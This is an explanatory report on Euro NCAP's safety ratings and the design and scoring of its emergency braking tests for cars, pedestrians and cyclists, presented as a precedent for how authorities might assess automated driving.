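# Euro NCAP's scenario tests as a precedent for assessing automated driving

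## What Euro NCAP is and how a rating differs from a legal approval

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, is an association that tests new cars and publishes a safety rating for each, from zero to five stars. It began in the 1990s with crash tests. Since 2014 the stars have also depended on automatic emergency braking (AEB), a system that brakes by itself when its sensors indicate that a collision is imminent. Euro NCAP scores AEB by staging traffic conflicts on a test track, with a soft dummy in the car's path.

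Authorities now have to judge cars that drive themselves, and staged conflicts of this kind are one obvious way to do it. Euro NCAP has used them to score driver assistance for more than a decade, long enough for manufacturers to adapt to the tests and for crash data to accumulate. What authorities can learn from that record depends in large part on what kind of judgement a Euro NCAP rating is. A car needs legal approval before anyone may sell it, but it can be sold without any Euro NCAP stars.

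### Who runs the programme and who pays

The British Department of Transport was Euro NCAP's first backer. The Swedish National Road Administration, the International Automobile Federation (FIA) and a consumer-testing group called International Testing joined it in November 1996, according to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016). This is an inside account, as van Ratingen is Euro NCAP's secretary general. The paper also reports that in the mid-1990s European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which a car hit a rigid block to check how far the steering column moved. Global NCAP, the international body for new car assessment programmes, recalled in *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* that nobody published the results, so buyers could not compare cars. Euro NCAP published its first results, covering seven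 small cars, in February 1997.

By 2015 Euro NCAP had twelve members. Seven were governments: the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the region of Catalonia. The other five were the FIA, the German and Italian motoring clubs, a consumer federation and Thatcham, a British research centre for motor insurers. Affiliate members, such as the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention, which joined in April (Euro NCAP, 2026), take part in the technical working groups. Full members also sit on the Steering Committee, which Euro NCAP says guides strategy and decisions on the testing programme.

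Euro NCAP says on its website that it is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. That fairly describes its membership rules, but governments made up most of its membership in 2015, and industry engineers help with the technical work. For example, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues present the 2026 crash tests on behalf of the working groups in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, and two of them work for Volvo Cars and the restraint supplier Joyson Safety Systems.

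Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car pays for its tests. Euro NCAP says a full assessment costs several hundred thousand euros and uses at least six cars, four of which are wrecked. Each member sponsors at least one car a year, but manufacturers often nominate their own models, and so pay for the tests behind many of the ratings.

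To keep sponsors from influencing the result, Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the test car. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that staff may buy it anonymously from a dealer, pick it at the factory or draw it at random from production, and the procedure is the same whoever pays. The car must come from series production and have the latest software. If inspectors find what looks like a prototype part, the test has to be repeated, and Euro NCAP takes that maker's next two models from dealers or the factory at least a month after the first customer deliveries. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, but no make may go to the same one more than three times in a row.

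These rules make it hard to submit a specially prepared car, but a manufacturer can still prepare the whole model for the test because the protocols are public. This weakness matters more for software than for the car's physical structure, and it is one reason the 2026 protocols vary the scenarios.

Around 90 percent of new cars sold have a valid rating. Euro NCAP assesses one variant of each model, based on the best-seller, and generally counts only the safety equipment that every buyer gets as standard. Since 2016, a manufacturer has been able to earn a second, higher rating for cars with an optional safety pack. To do so under the current rules, it must commit to fitting that pack to at least half the cars it sells.

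### What the stars mean

Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* defines five stars as excellent crash protection plus state-of-the-art crash avoidance, and three stars as an average level of safety. A car with zero stars meets the legal standards and can be sold, but it lacks important modern safety technology. *Safe passenger cars*, by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, likewise states that merely meeting the approval requirements earns no stars.

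At first Euro NCAP gave separate star scores for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. By 2007 so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the score no longer distinguished between them, and the scheme had no way to credit systems that prevent crashes. In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced the separate scores with a single overall rating that combined adult, child and pedestrian protection with a new area called Safety Assist. A car that did badly in any one area could not get the top rating. Emergency braking, added in 2014, did not fit neatly into these areas. Low-speed braking counted under adult protection because it prevents whiplash, while high-speed braking counted under Safety Assist.

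The scheme that Euro NCAP (2025) announced for 2026 instead has four stages that follow the course of a crash, each worth up to 100 points. The table gives the minimum for five stars. The thresholds are lower at first to give manufacturers time to adapt.

| Stage | Main contents | 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Occupant and driver monitoring, speed assistance, cruise control | 60 | 70 | 80 |
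| Crash Avoidance | Emergency braking, lane support, low-speed collisions | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | Crash tests, injury risk to pedestrians and cyclists | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information, emergency calls, getting people out | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The minimum score drops by ten points for each star fewer. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), the weakest stage sets the star rating, not an average of the stages, though some extra limits apply. The protocol also allows up to five surplus points to be transferred between neighbouring stages among the first three.

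A car with 58 points in Safe Driving, 85 in Crash Avoidance, 95 in Crash Protection and 90 in Post-Crash Safety can borrow two points from Crash Avoidance to reach 60 in Safe Driving. The same car would earn five stars in 2026, four in 2027 and three in 2028, so a star rating means little without its year.

The programme and the law around it developed in these steps:

- **1996:** The first backers come together in Euro NCAP.
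- **1997:** Euro NCAP publishes its first crash-test results.
- **2009:** The overall rating replaces the separate star scores.
- **2014:** Emergency braking begins to count towards the stars.
- **2019:** The European Union adopts the General Safety Regulation, which makes emergency braking compulsory in new vehicles.
- **2020:** Euro NCAP launches a separate grading for assisted driving, outside the stars.
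- **2023:** Motorcyclists enter the crash avoidance tests.
- **2026:** The four stages take effect, along with more variable scenarios.

### Rating and type approval

Type approval is the legal permission to sell a vehicle model. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements. The authority designates a laboratory or inspection body, called a technical service, to do the testing. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, and the owner can use it to register the car.

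A manufacturer needs legal approval to sell a car. A Euro NCAP rating is voluntary in that the manufacturer may sell a car with a poor one, but it can't refuse to have the car rated. Any Euro NCAP member may nominate a model that is on sale and pay for the tests. If the manufacturer then withholds the technical data that some of the assessments require, the car scores nothing for those parts. Euro NCAP won't begin testing until it has the car's approval certificate.

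An approval test has a pass mark, whereas a rating measures how far a car goes beyond it. Ellway and colleagues explain that in its early crash tests, Euro NCAP used limits that European researchers had developed for legislation as the bottom of its scale and added stricter limits at the top. For the chest of the standard male dummy, compression of 50 mm corresponded to a 50 percent risk of serious injury and 22 mm to a 5 percent risk. With a single pass mark at 50 mm, a car that measured 49 mm and one that measured 22 mm would both pass. On Euro NCAP's scale, the first earns almost nothing and the second earns full marks, which gives engineers a reason to keep improving a car that already meets the legal limit.

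Euro NCAP used to revise its protocols about every two years, according to *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*, and from 2026 it revises them every three. Under its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of its three-year period plus two more such periods, or between six and nine years, although Euro NCAP tells buyers on its website "up to six". The law also changes, but at irregular intervals. Lawmakers replaced a 2007 directive with the 2018 regulation, which they had amended six times by July 2024.

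Speed assistance shows how ratings and legal approval interact. Euro NCAP has rewarded it since 2009. In 2022 the European Union made an intelligent version, which recognises the speed limit, compulsory for new vehicle types. From 2026 Euro NCAP checks on real roads whether the car identifies the limit correctly, which the European Transport Safety Council welcomed in *Euro NCAP* (2026). Once a feature is compulsory, fitting it no longer distinguishes one car from another, so Euro NCAP has to require something harder.

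The European Parliament and the Council adopt the approval regulation, and a national authority applies its requirements to each model. Under the earlier directive, a manufacturer could apply in any member state, and one approval covered the whole Union, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. At Euro NCAP, the members decide the programme and the secretariat runs it. In both systems, the manufacturer has some say in who examines its car. An approval authority can withdraw an approval, but Euro NCAP can at most publish a bad score or take down a good one.

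This distinction matters for automated driving, where the first decision is whether to allow the car on the road at all. If a rating overstates an ordinary car's safety, buyers are misinformed, but the car has still met the legal minimum. An approval test that makes the same mistake about an automated car has no earlier check behind it, so only later checks can catch the error. The requirement for later checks is modest, since each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a focus on emissions, according to EUbusiness' *Car type approval*.

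### What the driver still has to do

The technologies are easiest to tell apart by what the human does. With emergency braking, the human drives, and the system does nothing for most of the car's life. It brakes for a second or two if the driver fails to react.

With assisted driving, the car maintains its speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its place in the lane, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to correct it at any moment, without waiting for a warning. The engineering body SAE International classes this as Level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5. A car that controls only speed or only steering is Level 1, and emergency braking is Level 0 because it doesn't take over any part of the driving for a sustained period.

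Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system needs no supervision while it is in use. The person at the wheel may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, and Level 5 would do the same on any road a human could drive. A driver still has a chance to brake when emergency braking fails to respond to a pedestrian, but there may be nobody watching the road when an automated car fails in the same way.

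Three more terms describe the tests. A **scenario** is a scripted conflict, such as a car on a motorway pulling into your lane ahead of you, with parameters that the tester can set. These include the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how long the lane change takes and how hard the other car then brakes. A **test case** is a scenario with all its parameters fixed, so that a laboratory can run and repeat it. For example, your car might travel at 110 km/h and the other at 80 km/h, with a gap of 40 metres, a three-second lane change and no braking. The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a motorway system, these might be divided roads, speeds up to 130 km/h and no snow, which would exclude the same merge in a snowstorm.

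An authority has to know that boundary before it can say which scenarios matter. *Development of freeway-based test scenarios for applying new car assessment program* summarises a procedure in which the authority sets the operational design domain and the driving requirements, and decides whether the car may use real roads.

Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five parameters in the merge would take 100,000 runs, even without varying the weather or the light. At one run every ten minutes, day and night, a track would need almost two years for this one scenario. Any track programme therefore tests a small sample, and the choice of sample determines how well a good score predicts performance in the untested cases.

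## How an emergency braking test is built and scored

In Euro NCAP's simplest emergency braking test, the test car drives at a steady speed straight at a soft replica of a car standing on the track, and nobody touches the brake. If the system doesn't stop the test car in time, the laboratory records the speed at which it hits the replica.

### One run at 50 km/h

The laboratory first brings the car to a standard condition. Under Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2017), which set the rules for 2018, technicians load a new car with 200 kg, including the driver and the instruments. They run in the tyres and condition the brakes with 23 stops. If the system lets the driver adjust how early it reacts, the technicians choose the middle setting. The manufacturer may ask for up to 100 km of driving on ordinary roads beforehand to calibrate the sensors.

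A robot steers the car, and in some tests another robot works the brake pedal. The instruments take at least 100 readings a second and measure speed to 0.1 km/h and position to 3 cm. The run officially begins four seconds before the car would hit the target, which at 50 km/h is about 56 metres away. From then until the system warns or brakes, the car must stay between 50 and 51 km/h and within 5 cm of its intended line. It may not rotate faster than one degree per second, and the steering wheel may not turn faster than 15 degrees per second. If any of these limits is exceeded, the run is invalid. The run ends when the car stops or touches the target.

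How late the system can brake depends on the car's stopping distance, d = v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. The track must have enough grip for a standard tyre to brake at about 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, so 9 m/s² is a reasonable figure for a hard stop. From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car then needs 13.9²/18, or about 10.7 metres, to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in 0.77 seconds, so full braking must begin at least 0.77 seconds before the predicted impact. In practice the system must start braking a little sooner, because brake pressure takes time to build.

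That limit equals v/2a, so it grows in proportion to speed, from 0.31 seconds at 20 km/h to 1.23 seconds at 80 km/h. Higher speeds are harder because the system must start braking earlier, when an attentive driver might still be about to brake or steer away. Small delays also raise the impact speed substantially. At 50 km/h, a car that starts full braking 0.70 seconds before impact still hits the target at 15 km/h, and one that starts at 0.60 seconds hits it at 24 km/h.

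### The soft car and its radar signature

The German motoring club ADAC developed the first target, an inflatable car rear. Schram, Williams and van Ratingen acknowledge its limits in *Implementation of Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, Euro NCAP's own account of the 2014 tests. The target was half a car long, worked only for a straight approach from behind, and was unusually easy to detect, especially by radar.

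In 2018 Euro NCAP replaced it with the Global Vehicle Target, a complete white hatchback that sensors can recognise from any side. It rides on a flat motorised platform. Euro NCAP's *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (2018) lists the target as 4.02 metres long and 1.71 metres wide, with a weight of about 110 kg. AB Dynamics' *Soft Car 360 Product Specification* (2024) describes a foam body under printed vinyl skins that a crew can assemble in under eight minutes.

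The developers of the car target had the most trouble with its radar signature. *3D Car Target for Future Vehicle Testing*, by Grover, Avery and Silberling, describes workshops in 2015 and 2016 at which carmakers and suppliers tried out prototypes. (Silberling worked for Dynamic Research, the company that designed the target.) A real car reflects radar most strongly from its rear end, with weaker echoes from the axles and the underbody. One prototype returned strong echoes from inside its own body, which the sensors' software interpreted as a queue of car rears, packed closer together than real cars could be. Three large suppliers helped fix this by closing off the front and rear of the structure with reflective material and hanging absorbent skirts along the sides.

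The specification expresses the signature as a radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar back to the sensor. The scale is logarithmic, in decibels relative to one square metre. For one common Bosch sensor, the target must measure 16 decibels, give or take 6, at distances beyond 48 metres. That range corresponds to 10 to 158 square metres, so one acceptable target may reflect about sixteen times as strongly as another. At shorter distances the sensor covers only part of the target, and the required value falls by 0.004 × (48 − R)² decibels, where R is the distance in metres. At 10 metres it is about 10 decibels. Reflections off the ground strengthen or cancel the echo at particular distances, so technicians move a radar slowly towards the target from 100 metres to 5 metres, three times, and fit a curve to the readings.

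The European associations of carmakers and suppliers approved the final version as an acceptable stand-in for a real car. Regulators and consumer programmes could then share one target, which reduced the number of tests a manufacturer had to run. But Grover and colleagues saw a drawback in sharing one target, because having to cope with the different targets used around the world had probably made systems more robust on the road. They conceded that one small hatchback does not fully represent pick-ups, saloons or minivans. A standard from ISO (2021), the international standards body, now defines the target and covers only small and medium-sized cars.

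### Three ways to hit the car in front

Euro NCAP's first three car-to-car scenarios all involve running into the vehicle ahead. For a stationary target, the 2018 rules set test speeds of 10 to 50 km/h for automatic braking and 30 to 80 km/h for warnings.

In the moving scenario, the target travels ahead at a constant 20 km/h and the test car approaches at 30 to 80 km/h. The difference in speed determines the difficulty. A car doing 80 km/h closes on the target at 60 km/h, so it can start full braking as late as 0.93 seconds before it would otherwise hit the target, compared with 1.23 seconds if the target were standing still.

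In the braking scenario, both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, either 12 or 40 metres apart, and the target then brakes at either 2 or 6 m/s². These four test cases differ greatly in difficulty. With a 12-metre gap and hard braking, the target stops after 16 metres, which leaves the test car 28 metres in all. It needs 10.7 of them to stop, so it must be braking fully within about 1.25 seconds of the target starting to slow. With a 40-metre gap and gentle braking, it has about 5.6 seconds. (Both figures ignore the second or so that the target may take to reach its full deceleration.)

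Some systems also warn the driver, and Euro NCAP tests the warning with a robot that brakes in the driver's place. The robot waits 1.2 seconds after the warning sounds, then presses the pedal with a force that would slow the car at 4 m/s² in ordinary driving. To stop in time from 80 km/h at that rate, the robot would need the warning 4.0 seconds before impact, which is when the test run begins. If the car detects the emergency and boosts the braking to 9 m/s², 2.4 seconds is enough. Euro NCAP gives credit for warnings only when the car has such a boost.

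### From rear-end crashes to junctions

The 2014 programme contained only these rear-end scenarios, split into two groups. AEB City covered automatic braking for a stationary car at up to 50 km/h. AEB Inter-Urban covered all three scenarios at up to 80 km/h, but tested only the warning for the stationary car. According to Schram and colleagues, four European research groups had already proposed similar tests based on studies of real rear-end crashes, and Euro NCAP's working group chose the ones that overlapped. Carmakers were not in the working group, but they took part in some of the research groups and discussed the procedures with it. Euro NCAP published trial results for eight cars in *On the Road with Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2013), before the first official ratings.

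In every 2014 run, the test car followed the target's centreline. The new target let Euro NCAP add offset impacts in 2018. Euro NCAP defined overlap as the share of the test car's width that lies in line with the target, and tested five positions: 100 percent overlap, and 75 and 50 percent overlap on each side. An offset target makes the braking decision more difficult because the system must judge whether the car will clip the target or pass it.

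Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2019) added a turn across oncoming traffic to the 2020 rules. The test car turns at 10, 15 or 20 km/h while the target approaches at 30, 45 or 55 km/h, which gives nine test cases. If the car fails to brake in time, the laboratory's robot may brake instead to prevent a collision.

In 2023 Euro NCAP added crossing and head-on scenarios. Its *AEB C2C Test Protocol* justifies them as common crash types in which drivers struggle with complex road layouts and have to judge the movements of other traffic. In the crossing scenario, the two vehicles meet at right angles at a junction, with the test car either already moving or pulling away from a stop. In one head-on scenario, the oncoming car drifts into the test car's lane, and in the other it moves there deliberately to overtake.

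Laboratories don't run the head-on scenarios, so manufacturers submit a dossier of evidence instead. With each car travelling at 70 km/h, the closing speed is 140 km/h, above the 120 km/h limit for striking the target in the 2018 specification. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) widens the ranges of speeds and impact positions but still leaves head-on cases out of the routine track runs because they could damage the equipment or injure people.

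Over the same period Euro NCAP also developed tests with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Rear-end scenarios came to make up a smaller share of the car-to-car score, going from 3.5 of 6 points in Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2019) to 3.5 of 9 in the 2023 rules.

### How impact speeds become points

The 2014 scoring gave credit in proportion to the speed removed before impact:

score = (closing speed at the start − closing speed at impact) / closing speed at the start × points available

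Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a target moving at 20 km/h, and braking cuts the closing speed from 30 km/h to 10 km/h before they touch. The car has removed two-thirds of the closing speed, so it earns two-thirds of the points for that test speed. Testing began at a low speed and rose in steps of 10 km/h until the car first hit the target. The laboratory then lowered the test speed by 5 km/h and continued upward in steps of 5 km/h until the system removed less than 5 km/h before impact. Speeds at which German accident data showed more crashes were worth more points.

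Offsets multiplied the number of test cases, so from 2018 Euro NCAP asked manufacturers to predict the results. For every combination of speed and overlap in the stationary and moving scenarios, the manufacturer submits a colour that stands for a range of impact speeds. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2023) gives these bands for a test at 50 km/h with a stationary or braking target:

| Colour | Impact speed | Share of the points |
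|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 5 km/h | 100% |
| Yellow | 5 to under 15 km/h | 75% |
| Orange | 15 to under 30 km/h | 50% |
| Brown | 30 to under 40 km/h | 25% |
| Red | 40 km/h or more | 0% |

A car can therefore get a green result even if it hits the target lightly. At speeds up to 20 km/h, however, it must avoid the stationary target completely or it scores no points for that scenario.

For automatic braking, the 2023 grid has 45 stationary and 55 moving test cases. Euro NCAP picks ten of these at random, in proportion to the predicted colours but excluding red, and the laboratory runs them. The manufacturer can pay for up to ten more. Euro NCAP then divides the score achieved in these runs by the score predicted for them to get a correction factor, and multiplies the results for both scenarios by it. The factor falls if the predictions were too high and can exceed 1 if they were too low,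 but no scenario can earn more than its maximum score.

Ten runs will usually expose widespread exaggeration but can easily miss isolated faults. If 20 of the hundred predictions were too optimistic, a random draw of ten would miss all of them about 10 percent of the time. If only five were, it would miss them all 58 percent of the time. Missing a few may be tolerable in a rating, where a few wrong cells barely change the score, even though those cells could be the dangerous ones.

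### Scoring a hypothetical car

A hypothetical carmaker predicts that its car will avoid the stationary target in every test up to 40 km/h. For the 45 km/h tests, it predicts yellow for the two 50 percent overlaps and green for the rest. For the 50 km/h tests, it predicts orange for the two 50 percent overlaps and yellow for the 75 and 100 percent overlaps.

For each speed, Euro NCAP averages the scores at the five overlaps, counting the full overlap twice. At 45 km/h this gives (0.75 + 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 + 0.75)/6 = 0.917, and at 50 km/h it gives (0.5 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/6 = 0.667. The speeds from 15 to 35 km/h are worth two points each, and 10, 40, 45 and 50 km/h are worth one each. The car earns all 12 points available from 10 to 40 km/h, so its total is 12 + 0.917 + 0.667 = 13.58 of 14 points, or 97.0 percent.

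Suppose the maker also predicts green for every moving test. The ten verification runs would consist of about nine green cases and one yellow, with a predicted score of 9 × 1 + 0.75 = 9.75. The nine green runs go as predicted, but the yellow one, at 50 km/h and full overlap, ends with an impact at 18 km/h. Euro NCAP allows 2 km/h either way for differences between laboratories, so an impact at 16 km/h would still have counted as yellow, but 18 km/h is orange. The actual score is 9.5, and the correction factor is 9.5/9.75 = 0.974. Because the factor applies to the whole grid, this error lowers the car's score by about 0.05 points, more than eight times as much as it would if it affected only its own cell.

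With some assumed results for the other tests, the full car-to-car score looks like this:

| Part of the assessment | What the car does | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 97.0%, corrected by 0.974 | 0.945 | 1.0 |
| Slower car ahead | 100%, corrected by 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.0 |
| Braking car ahead | Avoids three of four collisions and hits at 10 km/h in the other | 0.938 | 1.0 |
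| Warning of a stationary car | Green from 55 to 70 km/h, yellow at 75 and 80 km/h | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | Avoids six of nine collisions | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| Crossing, automatic braking | Avoids all at 20–40 km/h, removes at least 30 km/h at 50 and 60 km/h, fails when pulling away | 1.288 | 2.0 |
| Crossing, warning | Avoids all collisions | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Head-on | Dossier shows 12 km/h removed in each of four cases | 0.500 | 1.0 |
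| Extra warnings and seat belts | Tightens the belts before impact but has no extra warning | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **7.020** | **9.0** |

Euro NCAP rates any score above 6.75 points as "good". This car gets that rating even though it hits a third of the oncoming cars when turning and never brakes for crossing traffic when it pulls away from a stop.

### Why the conditions are fixed, and what that leaves out

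Euro NCAP uses several laboratories in different countries, and a manufacturer whose car loses points needs to know that another laboratory would have found the same. This is difficult because a small change in approach speed can cause a large change in impact speed. If a car always begins full braking 10.7 metres from the target and so just stops from 50 km/h, then at 51 km/h it would hit the target at √(51² − 50²), or about 10 km/h, and drop from green to yellow. An error of 2 percent in the approach speed would thus lose the car a quarter of the points in that test case. Schram and colleagues acknowledged that such strict tolerances may not always be necessary to judge whether a system works, but chose them to make results repeatable.

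The 2018 rules also control the car's surroundings. Laboratories test on dry, level tarmac at 5 to 40 °C, in light of at least 2,000 lux, and never drive towards or away from direct sun. Wind must stay below 10 m/s and visibility above 1 km. Nothing that might disturb the sensors may stand within 3 metres of the car's path, and the car may not pass under signs or bridges. The background must be plain, without shiny surfaces or anything shaped like a vehicle.

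Each fixed condition removes a source of variation from the score, along with any evidence of how the car copes with that variation. The effect of grip is the easiest to calculate. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car that only just stopped in time from 50 km/h on the dry track hits the target at 33 km/h, unless it detects the poor grip and brakes earlier. The effects of low sun, darkness and roadside clutter can't be calculated this way because they depend on each system's sensors and software, so they need separate tests or evidence from crash data.

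Ten verification runs spread over different test cases also can't show whether a car that stopped once would stop 99 times in 100 under the same conditions.

These runs also do not measure false alarms. The car is on a collision course in every run, so braking is always the right response, and a system that braked for every shadow and manhole cover could still get full marks. Manufacturers have other reasons to avoid false alarms, because owners would complain and following drivers might hit the car from behind. Under the 2026 protocol, Euro NCAP asks for evidence of a low false-alarm rate when a system slows the car by more than 35 km/h from a speed of at least 40 km/h, and it may check with runs in which the car should not brake.

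## Tests for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists accounted for 47 percent of Europe's 26,000 road deaths in 2014, according to Euro NCAP (2015). Safety researchers call them vulnerable road users because they have no car body to protect them. Euro NCAP began testing emergency braking for pedestrians in 2016, then added cyclists in 2018 and motorcyclists in 2023.

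A stationary car in the lane ahead is already in the way, but a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and the braking system often has to act before it is clear which.

### From crash records to scenarios

Researchers sorted past crashes by their circumstances to decide which conflicts to stage. *Typical Pedestrian Accident Scenarios for the Testing of Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Lenard, Danton and colleagues, 2011) analysed 10,574 British police records from 2008 in which the front of a car had hit a pedestrian. Two insurer-backed research bodies paid for the work.

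Each record had eight features, including the lighting, the speed limit and the direction the pedestrian came from. To compare two crashes, the software scored their difference on each feature from 0 to 1 and added up the scores. It then merged the most similar crashes into groups, merged those groups into larger ones, and so on. The researchers stopped at 23 groups. The six largest held about 85 percent of the crashes. The table combines two of these six, which differ mainly in the side the pedestrian came from.

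| Type of crash | Share of crashes | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, car going straight, pedestrian in view | 39% | 24% |
| Daylight, car going straight, pedestrian hidden by a vehicle | 14% | 4% |
| Darkness, car going straight, pedestrian crossing | 21% | 42% |
| Car turning, nearly always in daylight | 6% | 3% |
| Darkness, pedestrian standing in the road or walking along it | 3% | 14% |
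| 17 smaller groups | 15% | 14% |

Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same groups, which Lenard and colleagues see as its main advantage. The groups still depend on choices about which features to include, how to scale them and when to stop merging. On their scale, for example, the difference between daylight and darkness counts as much as the difference between a toddler and a grown man.

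The police had recorded the speed limit but not the car's speed. The limit was 30 mph (48 km/h) or less in 92 percent of cases. The researchers took actual speeds from 175 crashes that investigators had studied at the scene. The average speed in the five largest groups ranged from 35 to 51 km/h, and the cars had slowed by only about 7 km/h before impact. These speeds fall within the range of 20 to 60 km/h that Euro NCAP later chose for its tests.

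The insurers' group then drew up five provisional tests. In these, a pedestrian would walk out from the pavement, walk out from behind an obstruction, run across from the far side, walk along the road ahead of the car, or cross a side road as the car turned into it. None of the tests specified darkness, even though the two groups of crashes in which pedestrians crossed in the dark included 42 percent of the fatal ones.

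The European research project AsPeCSS narrowed its list in a similar way. Wisch, Seiniger and colleagues (2013) identified seven crash scenarios from German and British data in *European project AsPeCSS* and divided each into daylight and darkness. They noted that a high proportion of the deaths and serious injuries happened in the dark, but the project chose three basic tests to develop first and left darkness for later tests if systems turned out to be sensitive to it.

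### The four pedestrian tests of 2016

Euro NCAP's working group chose four pedestrian tests by looking for overlap between the research projects' proposals, as it had for the car tests. Schram, Williams and colleagues describe the four tests in *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*. The nearside is the side of the car next to the pavement, and the farside is the side next to the oncoming lane. The impact location is the point across the car's front where it would hit the pedestrian if the car didn't brake, given as a percentage of the car's width.

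| Test | Pedestrian's speed | Impact location | Crash it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult from the farside | 8 km/h | 50% | Someone runs across the other lane into the car's lane |
| Adult from the nearside | 5 km/h | 25% | Someone steps off the pavement just before the car arrives |
| Adult from the nearside | 5 km/h | 75% | Someone steps off the pavement a little earlier |
| Child from the nearside | 5 km/h | 50% | A child runs out from behind two parked cars |

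The test car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h, in steps of 5 km/h. Euro NCAP counts only automatic braking, because it assumed that a driver would generally have too little time to respond to a warning.

Various projects had already built pedestrian dummies. After several workshops, Euro NCAP chose the adult and child dummies from vFSS, a project led by the testing company DEKRA. These were rigid, and carmakers and suppliers then developed a version with swinging legs. Radar measures movement from small shifts in the frequency of the echo, and more advanced radars recognise a pedestrian by the changing shifts that moving legs produce. Euro NCAP's protocol of June 2015 requires moving legs, a child dummy 1.15 metres tall, and a black shirt and blue trousers on both dummies.

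At approach speeds up to 40 km/h, the score depends on how much the car slows down, as in the 2014 car tests. Above 40 km/h, the car gets full points if it slows by at least 20 km/h and no points otherwise. In a worked example by Schram and colleagues, the car oddly earns more points for a harder impact. It gets half the points when it approaches at 40 km/h and hits the dummy at 20 km/h, but full points when it approaches at 45 km/h and hits the dummy at 25 km/h.

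The working group accepted this because it thought avoiding collisions entirely above 40 km/h was unrealistic at the time. Slowing the car by 20 km/h would at least lower the impact speed to a range where the shape and softness of the car's front can limit injuries.

The tests distinguished between the systems then available. *Test procedures and results for pedestrian AEB systems* (Seiniger, Hellmann and colleagues, 2015), published about a year before the tests took effect, reported scores for five cars ranging from around 10 percent to around 80 percent.

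### Braking before the pedestrian is in the way

The impact location largely determines how difficult a test is. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide and an adult walks out from the nearside at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s). In the 75 percent test, the pedestrian has walked 1.35 metres across the car's path when it hits them, which takes 1.35/1.39 = 0.97 seconds. In the 25 percent test, they have walked only 0.45 metres, which takes 0.32 seconds.

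To stop from 50 km/h, a car must begin full braking 0.77 seconds before it would hit the pedestrian dummy. In the 75 percent test, the system therefore has 0.2 seconds to react after the dummy enters the car's path. In the 25 percent test, the dummy is still 0.62 metres outside the path when full braking has to begin. A car that started braking only when the dummy entered the path would hit it at about 38 km/h, and a reduction of 12 km/h is too small to earn any points in a test at 50 km/h.

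In general, a car can wait for the pedestrian to enter its path and still stop in time only if

v/2a ≤ pw/u

where v is the car's speed, a its deceleration, p the impact location as a fraction, w the car's width and u the pedestrian's speed. With a deceleration of 9 m/s², the four tests compare as follows:

| Test | Time in the car's path before impact | Highest speed at which the car can wait |
|---|---|---|
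| Adult from the nearside, 75% | 0.97 s | 63 km/h |
| Child from the nearside, 50% | 0.65 s | 42 km/h |
| Adult from the farside, 50% | 0.41 s | 26 km/h |
| Adult from the nearside, 25% | 0.32 s | 21 km/h |

These figures leave out the pedestrian's size and the time needed for detection and for brake pressure to build, so a real system has less room than this. The 75 percent test is also easier because the pedestrian needs only another 0.32 seconds to get clear of the car, so a car that slows enough to arrive that much later misses the pedestrian without stopping.

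On the road, most people who walk up to a kerb stop there. A system that braked early for all of them would be intolerable in a town, and Wisch and colleagues assumed that designers would avoid false alarms "at virtually all costs". But the test dummy never stops at the kerb, so a manufacturer could improve its score by making the system more likely to predict that a pedestrian will keep walking.

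### Tests after dark

In 2016 laboratories tested only during the day. Schram and colleagues acknowledged that crash data showed darkness to be relevant, but said that Euro NCAP left it out for practical reasons. Early camera systems typically switched themselves off in poor light because they could not recognise pedestrians reliably. Of the six points available under the 2016 rules, five were for braking and one was for how the system dealt with the driver. Systems that stayed on in poor light earned some credit, but only as part of that one point, so a car that gave pedestrians no protection at night could still earn all five points for braking.

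Euro NCAP later added night tests, and its July 2019 protocol specifies the lighting. The setting resembles a main road in a town and is based on an analysis of German crash data. Street lamps provide an average of 16 to 22 lux along the car's path, about a hundredth of the minimum for a daylight test, and the pedestrian's path must have more than 5 lux throughout. Other light must stay below 1 lux, and the lamps must not dazzle the car's sensors.

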